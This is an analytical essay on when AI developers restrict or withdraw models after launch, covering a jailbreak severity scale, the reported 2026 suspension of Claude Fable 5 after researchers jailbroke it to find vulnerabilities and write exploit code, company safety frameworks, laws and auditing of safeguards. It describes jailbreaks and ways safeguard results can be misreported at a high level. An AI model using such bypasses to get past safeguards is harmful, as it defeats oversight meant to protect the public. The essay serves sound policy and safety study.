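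O'Brien and colleagues leave each company to choose who decides whether to restrict or withdraw a model, but they describe some useful precedents. On Toyota's production line, any worker can stop the line. In the COVID-19 vaccine trials, either the company or an independent safety board could pause a trial after a participant fell ill. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators reviewed its recommendation. AI developers could similarly let any of several people restrict a model but require an independent judgment before restoring it.

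The default matters most when people disagree about whether to restrict a model. If the model stays available until everyone agrees to restrict it, someone who wants to keep selling it only has to prolong the argument. A restriction that takes effect automatically gives that person a good reason to produce evidence quickly. Automatic restrictions will sometimes be mistakes, so they should usually be among the milder ones.

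A 14-day deadline is far too long for harms that take hours, so in those cases the restriction has to come before the confirmation. O'Brien and colleagues accept automatic restrictions where people would be too slow, and they give an example that combines automatic and human action. A model starts behaving strangely at 1 a.m., and when users mark more than 3% of its answers as unsatisfactory, software cuts off all but a few essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that something has interfered with users' requests. The chief executive is asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without asking anyone, which is possible only because the company's plan already gives the leader this authority.

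### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Regular tests measure how well a developer's safeguards work overall, but they don't determine how the developer should respond to a single reported jailbreak. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which grades a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Other public models or tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
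| Breadth: how many offensive tasks it works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization: how much effort turns it into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability: how easily attackers can obtain it | Months of specialist work, or a trusted researcher keeps it secret | Already public |

The developer adds up the scores and converts the sum into a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

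The developer can use its judgment to raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a flaw that will take a long time to repair and a jailbreak that becomes much worse when combined with others that haven't been fixed.

A one-way rule makes sense for a company with a commercial interest in low ratings. But the four scores also require judgment, especially capability gain. A company could get a low rating without overriding the result by arguing that other models do the same thing. The scale would be more convincing if someone other than the developer made that comparison.

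Scores can also change while the jailbreak stays the same. A jailbreak that only a trusted researcher knows scores zero for discoverability until the day someone posts it, when it gets the full score. In the Log4Shell example, capability gain falls as other tools catch up. A developer should therefore rescore open jailbreaks whenever one leaks or a comparable model comes out.

CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) proposes four axes for the US government to rate jailbreaks on, as an alternative to Anthropic's scale. Three resemble Anthropic's: how universal a jailbreak is, how dangerous the material it unlocks is, and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long agent run. Anthropic's scale has no separate axis for depth, which seems like a gap, since agents do much of their damage in long runs.

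Neither scale measures residual risk. Suppose a developer's residual risk is 0.4T and researchers report eight jailbreaks that each add 0.1T. All eight could rate as low, yet together they raise the total to 1.2T. Conversely, a critical jailbreak that exposes an unprotected risk of 100T for one hour adds only about 0.01T to the year's expected harm, provided attackers don't concentrate their attempts in that hour. A developer that loosens a classifier can also miss its control target without any jailbreak to grade. The CJS level helps a developer decide how urgently to respond to one report, but the developer still needs a KCI to know whether the deployment as a whole remains acceptable.

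Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a later version of the scale or any fixed response deadlines. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, it promises to start deploying preliminary measures immediately after confirming the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. But it doesn't set a deadline for confirmation or a default action if the preliminary measures fail, and those are the two parts of a trigger that matter most in a dispute.

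### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The model shares its underlying system with Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers soon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

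*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with senior US officials on Thursday. Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow.

The two sides describe those calls differently. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not heard of a national security threat before then. According to IAPP, a senior White House official said export controls were a last resort "after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes came at the end of a longer argument.

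The order arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model, wherever they lived. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic reports that the researchers found the safeguards extraordinarily strong. On 26 June, the government let approved US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension.

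The 99% figure comes from Anthropic and applies to one technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also describes the repair as a single filter tuned to what Amazon had reported. The figure is good evidence that Anthropic fixed the reported problem, but like any score on patched attacks, it can't serve as a KCI. CAISI's opinion is broader. If it also applies to the old safeguards, they were already strong when the government acted.

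Lifting the controls also depended on more than the repair. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to detect and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases models, and disclose malicious use. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to a new evaluation of "diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would end up with the wrong foreign users. A new classifier does little to reduce that risk if the wrong users can reach Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards.

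### Three judgments of the same jailbreak

The administration treated the finding as a breach of the barrier between a consumer product and a dangerous model. Tom's Hardware reports that Sacks claimed the jailbreak affected the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. In his June letter, Lutnick expressed a broader fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official told Axios that other models on the market didn't pose the same risk because none exceeded Mythos's level.

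Anthropic examined the jailbreak's output and said in its June statement that it contained a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration. On Anthropic's own scale, the capability gain would presumably be zero and the jailbreak would be CJS-0. Anthropic published the scale after the dispute, so this result is not independent evidence in its favor.

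In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris goes further than Anthropic and denies that the behavior was a bypass, since defenders need to find, fix and test flaws every day. She adds that the researchers used code with known or planted flaws and needed several manual steps to turn the output into test scripts. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report.

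Anthropic and Moussouris have the better case on what the report demonstrated. But known and planted flaws are a poor test of the government's fear, because weaker models can find many of them too. The important question is whether the same technique would have helped an attacker find a flaw that only Mythos could find. The blogger thezvi proposed a test of this in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. People would attack real, unpatched code containing a flaw that Mythos found and exploited but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. They would not know where the flaw was, and some would use the jailbroken Fable 5 while others used the two weaker models. If the Fable group did no better, the jailbreak would add nothing. This test would measure capability gain far more directly than an argument over the phone, and one successful attempt would have been a strong reason for urgent action.

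Some evidence supports caution about Fable 5's safeguards in general. CNAS notes that, according to the model's documentation, the UK's AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days. Anthropic maintains that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, but a jailbreak that works in agent tasks could be serious even if it isn't universal.

The government may also have had information it didn't share. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* links the order to a concern that a Chinese organisation had gained access to Mythos, but says it is unclear which organisation or how. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this concern with the company. Others doubted the stated motive, including Senator Warner, whom CyberScoop quotes asking whether "objective national security concerns" were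 behind the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

Anthropic says the new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users get a weaker answer instead of none. Suppose the change adds false alarms on 0.5% of coding requests. A programmer who makes 200 requests a day would get one extra downgrade a day, which is annoying but tolerable. At 5%, the programmer would get ten a day and might well switch to another company's model.

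Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. If Anthropic's 99% figure is right, she was wrong about the fix, but Anthropic concedes much of her second prediction. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the downgrades hurt the organizations that most need help, because most of them will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic's published classifier categories support her complaint, since they list secure coding, debugging and fixing simple vulnerabilities as harmless uses that the classifiers aren't intended to block.

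### What an agreed trigger would have changed

Nobody had agreed beforehand on how to measure the severity of a jailbreak. The administration seems to have judged this one largely by what the model behind the safeguards could do, which corresponds to R0, while Anthropic judged it by what had got past the safeguards. A trigger based on capability gain would have replaced the dispute between executives and officials with a test, such as thezvi's, that an outside laboratory could run in a few days.

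It would also have settled who runs the test. Anthropic chose Moussouris to review the report, and *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) says an unnamed source told Axios that the administration regarded her as a partisan opponent. Her experience made her a good choice technically, but the government was unlikely to accept a reviewer the company had picked on its own during a dispute. CAISI later did much of this work, and both sides seem to have accepted its role.

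A milder default during testing would have helped most. For instance, the parties could have agreed that Anthropic would widen Fable 5's margin and send anything related to software security to Opus 4.8 until the tests were finished. Students, writers and scientists would have kept the model. This would have been far from perfect, because the reported technique had already got past one classifier, and a margin wide enough to be certain of stopping it might have blocked a lot of ordinary programming. But a few days of these restrictions would have been much less disruptive than 19 days without the model.

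Written conditions for restoring access would probably have shortened the suspension. On 13 June, Sacks said the administration wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. By 30 June, the conditions also included the new commitments and the evaluation of diversion risk. Anthropic could have worked on all of these in parallel if it had known them on the first day. Mythos 5, the less protected model, came back first for a few approved organisations. This suggests that verified users could have had access from the start if somebody had drawn up a list of them before 9 June.

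Any such agreement could have done only so much, because a developer's trigger doesn't bind a government. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, testified that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and that no such review was required. If officials were mainly worried about foreign intelligence services, testing the jailbreak would not have addressed their concern. CNAS therefore wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a standing process that reproduces each reported jailbreak, tries it on other companies' models, grades it, and matches the response to the grade. The responses would range from a patch to cutting off public access, and would include helping likely victims strengthen their defenses.

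In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused its own internal use of a model built for long-running tasks and later restored access with added monitoring. This case was simpler because one organisation could decide everything and no outside customers lost a product. Anthropic's basis for restoring access was a new classifier that targets a known technique. Monitoring can in principle catch a problem that takes a new form, so it is a better response to uncertainty about what the model might do next, provided somebody can intervene in time. Developers that want practice at restricting a model could start with internal deployments, where mistakes do the least harm.

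### Weighing withdrawal against delay

Withdrawal can be better than doing nothing and still be the wrong choice, because a milder response may prevent most of the same harm. Suppose full withdrawal stops all the harm, but users lose 100 units of value a day. Restricting access to verified users stops 90% of the harm, and users lose 40 units. A wider margin stops 70%, and users lose 10. The table gives the harm prevented minus the value users lose.

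| Expected harm per day with no response | Wider margin | Verified users only | Full withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 25 | 5 | −50 |
| 200 | 130 | 140 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 690 | 860 | 900 |

Expected harm accounts for uncertainty about severity, so a 10% chance that a jailbreak causes 2,000 units of harm a day counts as 200 units a day. With these numbers, withdrawal is better than doing nothing once expected harm exceeds 100 units a day, but it is the best option only above 600. If the developer can't verify its users, that second threshold falls to 300. Preparing options between doing nothing and full withdrawal therefore makes withdrawal necessary less often.

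A risk tolerance, T, limits which of these responses are acceptable. If an open jailbreak puts risk at 10T, the wider margin would still leave it at 3T, which is too high even where that response gives users the best balance of benefits and drawbacks. Verified access would just meet the tolerance. The developer should first rule out every response that leaves risk above T, then choose the remaining one that burdens users least.

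The risk from delaying a restriction depends on how quickly attackers can cause harm. Fable 5's controls lasted 18 days. In the earlier example with a 51-day response window, leaving the model available for 18 days would raise risk from 0.2T to about 0.5T, so the developer could keep serving customers while it worked on a patch. If risk instead jumps to 10T at once, as it might with cyberattacks, 18 days would use up about half of a year's tolerated harm. A cyber jailbreak therefore justifies a restriction on the first day if it is dangerous but not if it is harmless, so it is worth preparing to measure severity quickly.

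Withdrawal also harms people who use the model for protection. Kahn describes an open letter in which about 100 security professionals argue that it is dangerous to take the best capabilities from defenders while adversaries advance. They also argue that Anthropic's models aren't uniquely good at finding and exploiting flaws, which weakens their first claim, since defenders who can get the same help elsewhere lose little when one model disappears. A stronger objection is that the order cut off Mythos 5's users, a small, trusted group doing defensive work, over a flaw in a different product's safeguards. As thezvi points out, the order also shut out AISI, one of the main outside testers of Anthropic's safeguards. A government that wants better evidence about a model should exempt outside testers from such an order.

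Companies are likely to withdraw a model too late when the choice is theirs. Withdrawal immediately reduces a developer's revenue and angers customers, who may move to a less careful competitor, while most of the harm from delay falls on other people. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers could pool part of the loss, as shipowners do through mutual insurance clubs, so that a company gets some compensation when it has to withdraw a model. The pool would need strict membership rules, because careless developers would otherwise have the most to gain from joining.

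## What company frameworks and laws require after launch

A written commitment can make it harder for a company to delay restricting a profitable model, but only if the commitment states how well the safeguards must work, when the company will retest them, and what the company will do if they fail. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all publish frameworks for managing severe risks, but each describes the required level of protection in words instead of numbers.

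### The four frameworks compared

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, dates from 17 April. The second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* dates from 8 April, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

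OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older and may soon change. The Next Web reported the rewrite on 18 August 2026 in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but OpenAI still used the existing version to classify Astra two weeks later. The table also draws on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), which describes how the company reviews safety.

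| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What level must safeguards reach? | For chemical and biological misuse, "at least as robust" as its first constitutional classifiers | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | An "acceptable level" of residual risk | Risk "moderate or lower" |
| How often does the company reassess them? | Jailbreak threat "continually"; Risk Report "every 3-6 months" | At each stage up to release | No fixed interval | "May be re-evaluated periodically" |
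| What prompts a new assessment? | A "significantly more capable" model | Moving to the next stage | A "material" capability increase | A major incident, new tools or wider access |
| What follows a bad result? | Delay, under conditions that depend on competitors | The model doesn't advance | Before launch, no release; afterwards, internal review | Before launch, more safeguards |
| Who checks from outside? | A reviewer in some cases; a yearly procedural review | No outsider, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee decisions | Experts or governments "where appropriate" | Experts "where appropriate" |

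The phrase "sufficiently minimize" comes from OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A post from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't mention a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". Meta's standard of "moderate or lower" is stricter than it sounds, because it means that the model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios Meta has described. But Meta still has to judge what counts as substantial.

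Anthropic's standard is the easiest to test, because somebody could attack the old and new classifiers with the same methods and compare the results. But the standard gets weaker as attackers improve. Suppose the first classifiers took 30 hours to break when they were new and take three hours now. A current classifier that takes four hours would pass, even though it offers far less protection than the first ones did when they were new. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

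OpenAI reviews a model's safety before it moves from research to internal use, and again before release. Release is the last stage, so the model has no later review to pass. OpenAI monitors its frontier models in most settings and plans to keep searching for jailbreaks during deployment, but outsiders can't tell from either activity what result would lead it to restrict a model.

Google reassesses a new version of a model if its new capabilities could undermine the case for release. After launch, it may also update its assessment of residual risk in response to incidents. An internal body reviews important updates, but the framework doesn't require Google to restrict the model if an update finds higher risk. Google also allows weaker safeguards where past data suggest that few people attempt misuse. This is risky because a low count of attempts can also mean that monitoring misses most of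 them.

Meta has the most useful list of events that prompt a new or updated report. It promises to update its published report "promptly" after a major incident or when a model gains wider access, and new tools can require a new report. But it presumes that "non-material" fine-tuning leaves the model's risk level unchanged, which needs checking because Meta's Llama-3.1-8B lost most of its refusals when Guo and colleagues retrained all its weights on harmless examples. Meta does require "at least equivalent mitigations" for the modified model, but someone still has to measure whether the mitigations are equivalent after fine-tuning.

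### SaferAI's assessment of 12 frameworks

Frameworks across the industry commonly lack numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

An imaginary company that copied the best practice found anywhere for each criterion would score 51%. The gap between this "peer ceiling" and the median varied greatly across the four parts of the assessment.

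| Part of the assessment | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment, which includes continuing monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation, which includes KRIs and KCIs | 17% | 28% |

Companies can copy much less from competitors on key control indicators (KCIs) than on governance, because even the best practices combined score only 28% on control indicators. All 12 companies also scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, T. Without a value for T, a company can't derive a control target from E ≥ 1 − T/R0, so any KCI threshold it chose would be arbitrary.

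SaferAI scored the companies against its own scheme, and Campos and Papadatos, who proposed the framework behind the criteria, also co-wrote the paper. A company that managed risk well by some other method could score badly. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring involves judgment and that written commitments may not reflect what companies actually do. The objection that SaferAI used its own scheme applies less to the peer ceiling, because the ceiling shows what other companies have already put in writing.

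The scores are also out of date for three of the four companies in the first table, because the assessment dates from 2025, before Anthropic, Google and Meta published the current versions of their frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 published policies, lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 2 of OpenAI's. Of the four companies' frameworks, only OpenAI's has no later version.

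Google has since made smaller changes than Anthropic, adding a governance section and "tracked capability levels" for risks that are significant but less severe. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, describes it as an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

### Anthropic's third policy

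According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level. Version 3.0, which Anthropic released on 24 February 2026, makes any promise to delay depend on what competitors do (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then waits until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can already make that case. It then waits until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

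Neither situation covers a competitor that has an equally capable model and weak safeguards. A "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. A model could give dangerous help with chemical weapons without meeting that definition, and neither promise would then apply if its safeguards failed. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

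Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Stelling and colleagues had already raised the main objection in 2025. Several companies measured their risk relative to competitors, which could let standards weaken across the industry. Like Anthropic, Google considers other companies' models when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model. No company has to restrict its model first if each can use the others' models to justify its own.

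Anthropic has added some protection against this. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the Risk Report.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong for a year-long pause, which could lose the company its place among the leading developers. It is much weaker for the responses a control target usually requires, such as switching off one feature for two weeks. Events in 2026 also suggest that companies can tolerate short pauses. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI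 προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, for reasons it said were unrelated to any security incident. OpenAI described its own pause as costly and said it didn't know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. Both companies interrupted training, though, and taking a product away from paying customers may be harder.

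Version 3 also introduced Risk Reports, which cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and assess the risk that remains after safeguards. The reports appear every three to six months, and each describes the situation up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic's first policy had called for a comprehensive assessment every three months. The second extended the interval to six months' worth of improvements to a model (or a fourfold increase in effective computing power), because three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods.

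A reader may therefore learn about a failure months after it happens. If a safeguard weakens just after the date one report covers, and the next report appears six months after the first, about seven months pass before the failure shows up in a Risk Report. Anthropic might find and repair the fault within days, but outsiders couldn't rely on learning that from the reports. The policy also requires extra analyses between reports when Anthropic has a significantly more capable or more dangerous model, but not when a safeguard weakens on an existing model.

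### Legal duties after launch

Laws in Europe and the United States now make some of these commitments enforceable. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking them since August 2026. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a developer can show that it complies by signing the Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria.

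The code has the strongest requirements for keeping evidence current. It calls for monitoring after launch and for an updated model report when the reasons for accepting a model's risk no longer hold. Developers must update the report before making a deliberate change that would undermine those reasons, such as adding powerful new tools. The most capable models need an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code also generally requires independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

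California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and review it every year. They must also publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. The law doesn't require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

All three set deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

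| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours |

These deadlines do little to protect a control target, because the clock mostly starts after something harmful has happened. A universal jailbreak that hasn't yet been used to cause serious harm generally isn't a reportable incident under SB 53. For slow harms, the response window may have closed long before the reporting clock starts. The EU's duty to update model reports is more useful, since a working universal jailbreak can undermine the case for release on the day somebody finds it.

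### Following a framework and meeting a target

Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. That depends heavily on how the company wrote the framework.

A law that enforces whatever companies choose to promise gives them a reason to promise as little as possible. Suppose two developers find that testers now need only four hours to get a harmful request answered. The first had promised to restrict its model within 14 days if the time fell below 5.5 hours. The second had promised "appropriate" safeguards and periodic reviews. If neither acts, only the first has clearly broken its promise, although the two models are equally vulnerable.

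The fine is also small for the companies concerned. SB 53's framework duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

Companies can also choose which document is subject to the law. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the European code. It covers incident reporting, model reporting and regular assessment of the framework itself. The Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI says includes practices beyond the legal requirements, remains a separate document. Anthropic also handles SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. A company that broke a promise in its voluntary policy might therefore not have broken the law.

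Requiring companies to meet a stated level of effectiveness would avoid much of this. Legislators could require every framework to contain a numerical KCI threshold, a maximum interval between tests and a default response. They could let each company choose the threshold, since setting one in law would be difficult while nobody can estimate R0 well. They could reserve fines for companies that hide a missed target or fail to carry out the response. A company that missed its target, reported it and restricted the model on time would not be fined, so it would have less reason to set an easy target.

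OpenAI has proposed something partly similar. InfoCom reports that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what role governments would have, and a check at each limit wouldn't catch a safeguard that fails between limits.

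### What an auditor would need to see

OpenAI's proposal also shows why a published number isn't enough. It would base the capability limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but according to InfoCom, they come from internal code and outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

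A KCI such as the average time testers need to break a safeguard is even easier to misreport, often by accident. An auditor would need at least the following to check one.

| What the auditor needs | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The KCI's definition and threshold, fixed before the test | The developer changes what counts as success after seeing the results |
| A list of every model version, platform and exemption | The test covers only the best-protected system |
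| Records of every test run, including abandoned ones | The developer reports the best of several results |
| The grader's instructions and a sample of its decisions | The grader marks harmful answers as harmless |
| The date and purpose of each patch | The developer has already patched against the attacks in the test |
| Ordinary customer accounts, to attack without warning | The tested system has stricter settings than the live one |

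Selective reporting can greatly increase the chance that safeguards that miss their target appear to meet it. If such safeguards have a 20% chance of passing any single test, a developer that runs five tests has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass to report.

Leaving a system out of the assessment matters as much. Suppose safeguards remove 95% of the risk on a developer's main product but only 60% on a cloud platform that carries a tenth of the traffic. If misuse is spread in proportion to traffic, overall effectiveness E is 91.5%. For a model with an R0 of 20T, residual risk is then 1.7T instead of T. If all attackers move to the weaker platform, it rises to 8T. An auditor who saw only the main product would report that the developer had met its target.

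Checking the grader takes a large sample. If an auditor rereads 300 answers that the grader marked as harmless and finds no mistakes, the grader's error rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three. When the control target permits only 1% of attacks to succeed, errors at that rate could hide a clear failure. The auditor would have to reread about 3,000 answers without finding a mistake to lower that upper limit to 0.1%.

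Anthropic's outside review falls well short of this. Anthropic must commission an external review only if a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that matters for judging the risk, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the report and have 30 days to comment on its evidence and reasoning, but the policy doesn't give them the right to test the safeguards by attacking them. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, not whether they worked.

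The rules on independence are better. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff, and they shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies for their income. Anthropic chooses them, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. This should help prevent another dispute like the one over Fable 5, in which the government reportedly distrusted a reviewer whom the company had picked alone. Anthropic admits that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this kind of review, and it describes its approach as an experiment.

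### How much to publish

An auditor can see everything in confidence, but publishing everything would help attackers. Records of successful red-team attacks contain jailbreaks that work until the developer blocks them. Results for each layer and topic would show attackers where to start, and held-out attacks could no longer serve as unseen tests. Even a single figure could do some harm. If a developer announced that the time to break its safeguards had fallen from 30 hours to three, more people might think it worth trying.

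These are good reasons to withhold methods, and to delay publishing bad results until the developer has repaired or restricted the model, but poor reasons to withhold results permanently. Skilled attackers can find out roughly how hard a safeguard is to break, while customers and regulators mostly can't. Companies also have an incentive to describe embarrassing results as dangerous.

Current rules reduce that temptation a little. Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and asks any external reviewers whether its redactions were justified. SB 53 lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but they must explain why and keep the full text for five years.

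A developer could safely publish more than these rules require. For each control target, it could state the threshold, the date of the last test, the number of independent techniques tried and whether the auditor agrees that the safeguards passed. Attackers could not learn from this how to get past the safeguards, but outsiders could see when a test was overdue and whether the developer had lowered the threshold since the last test.
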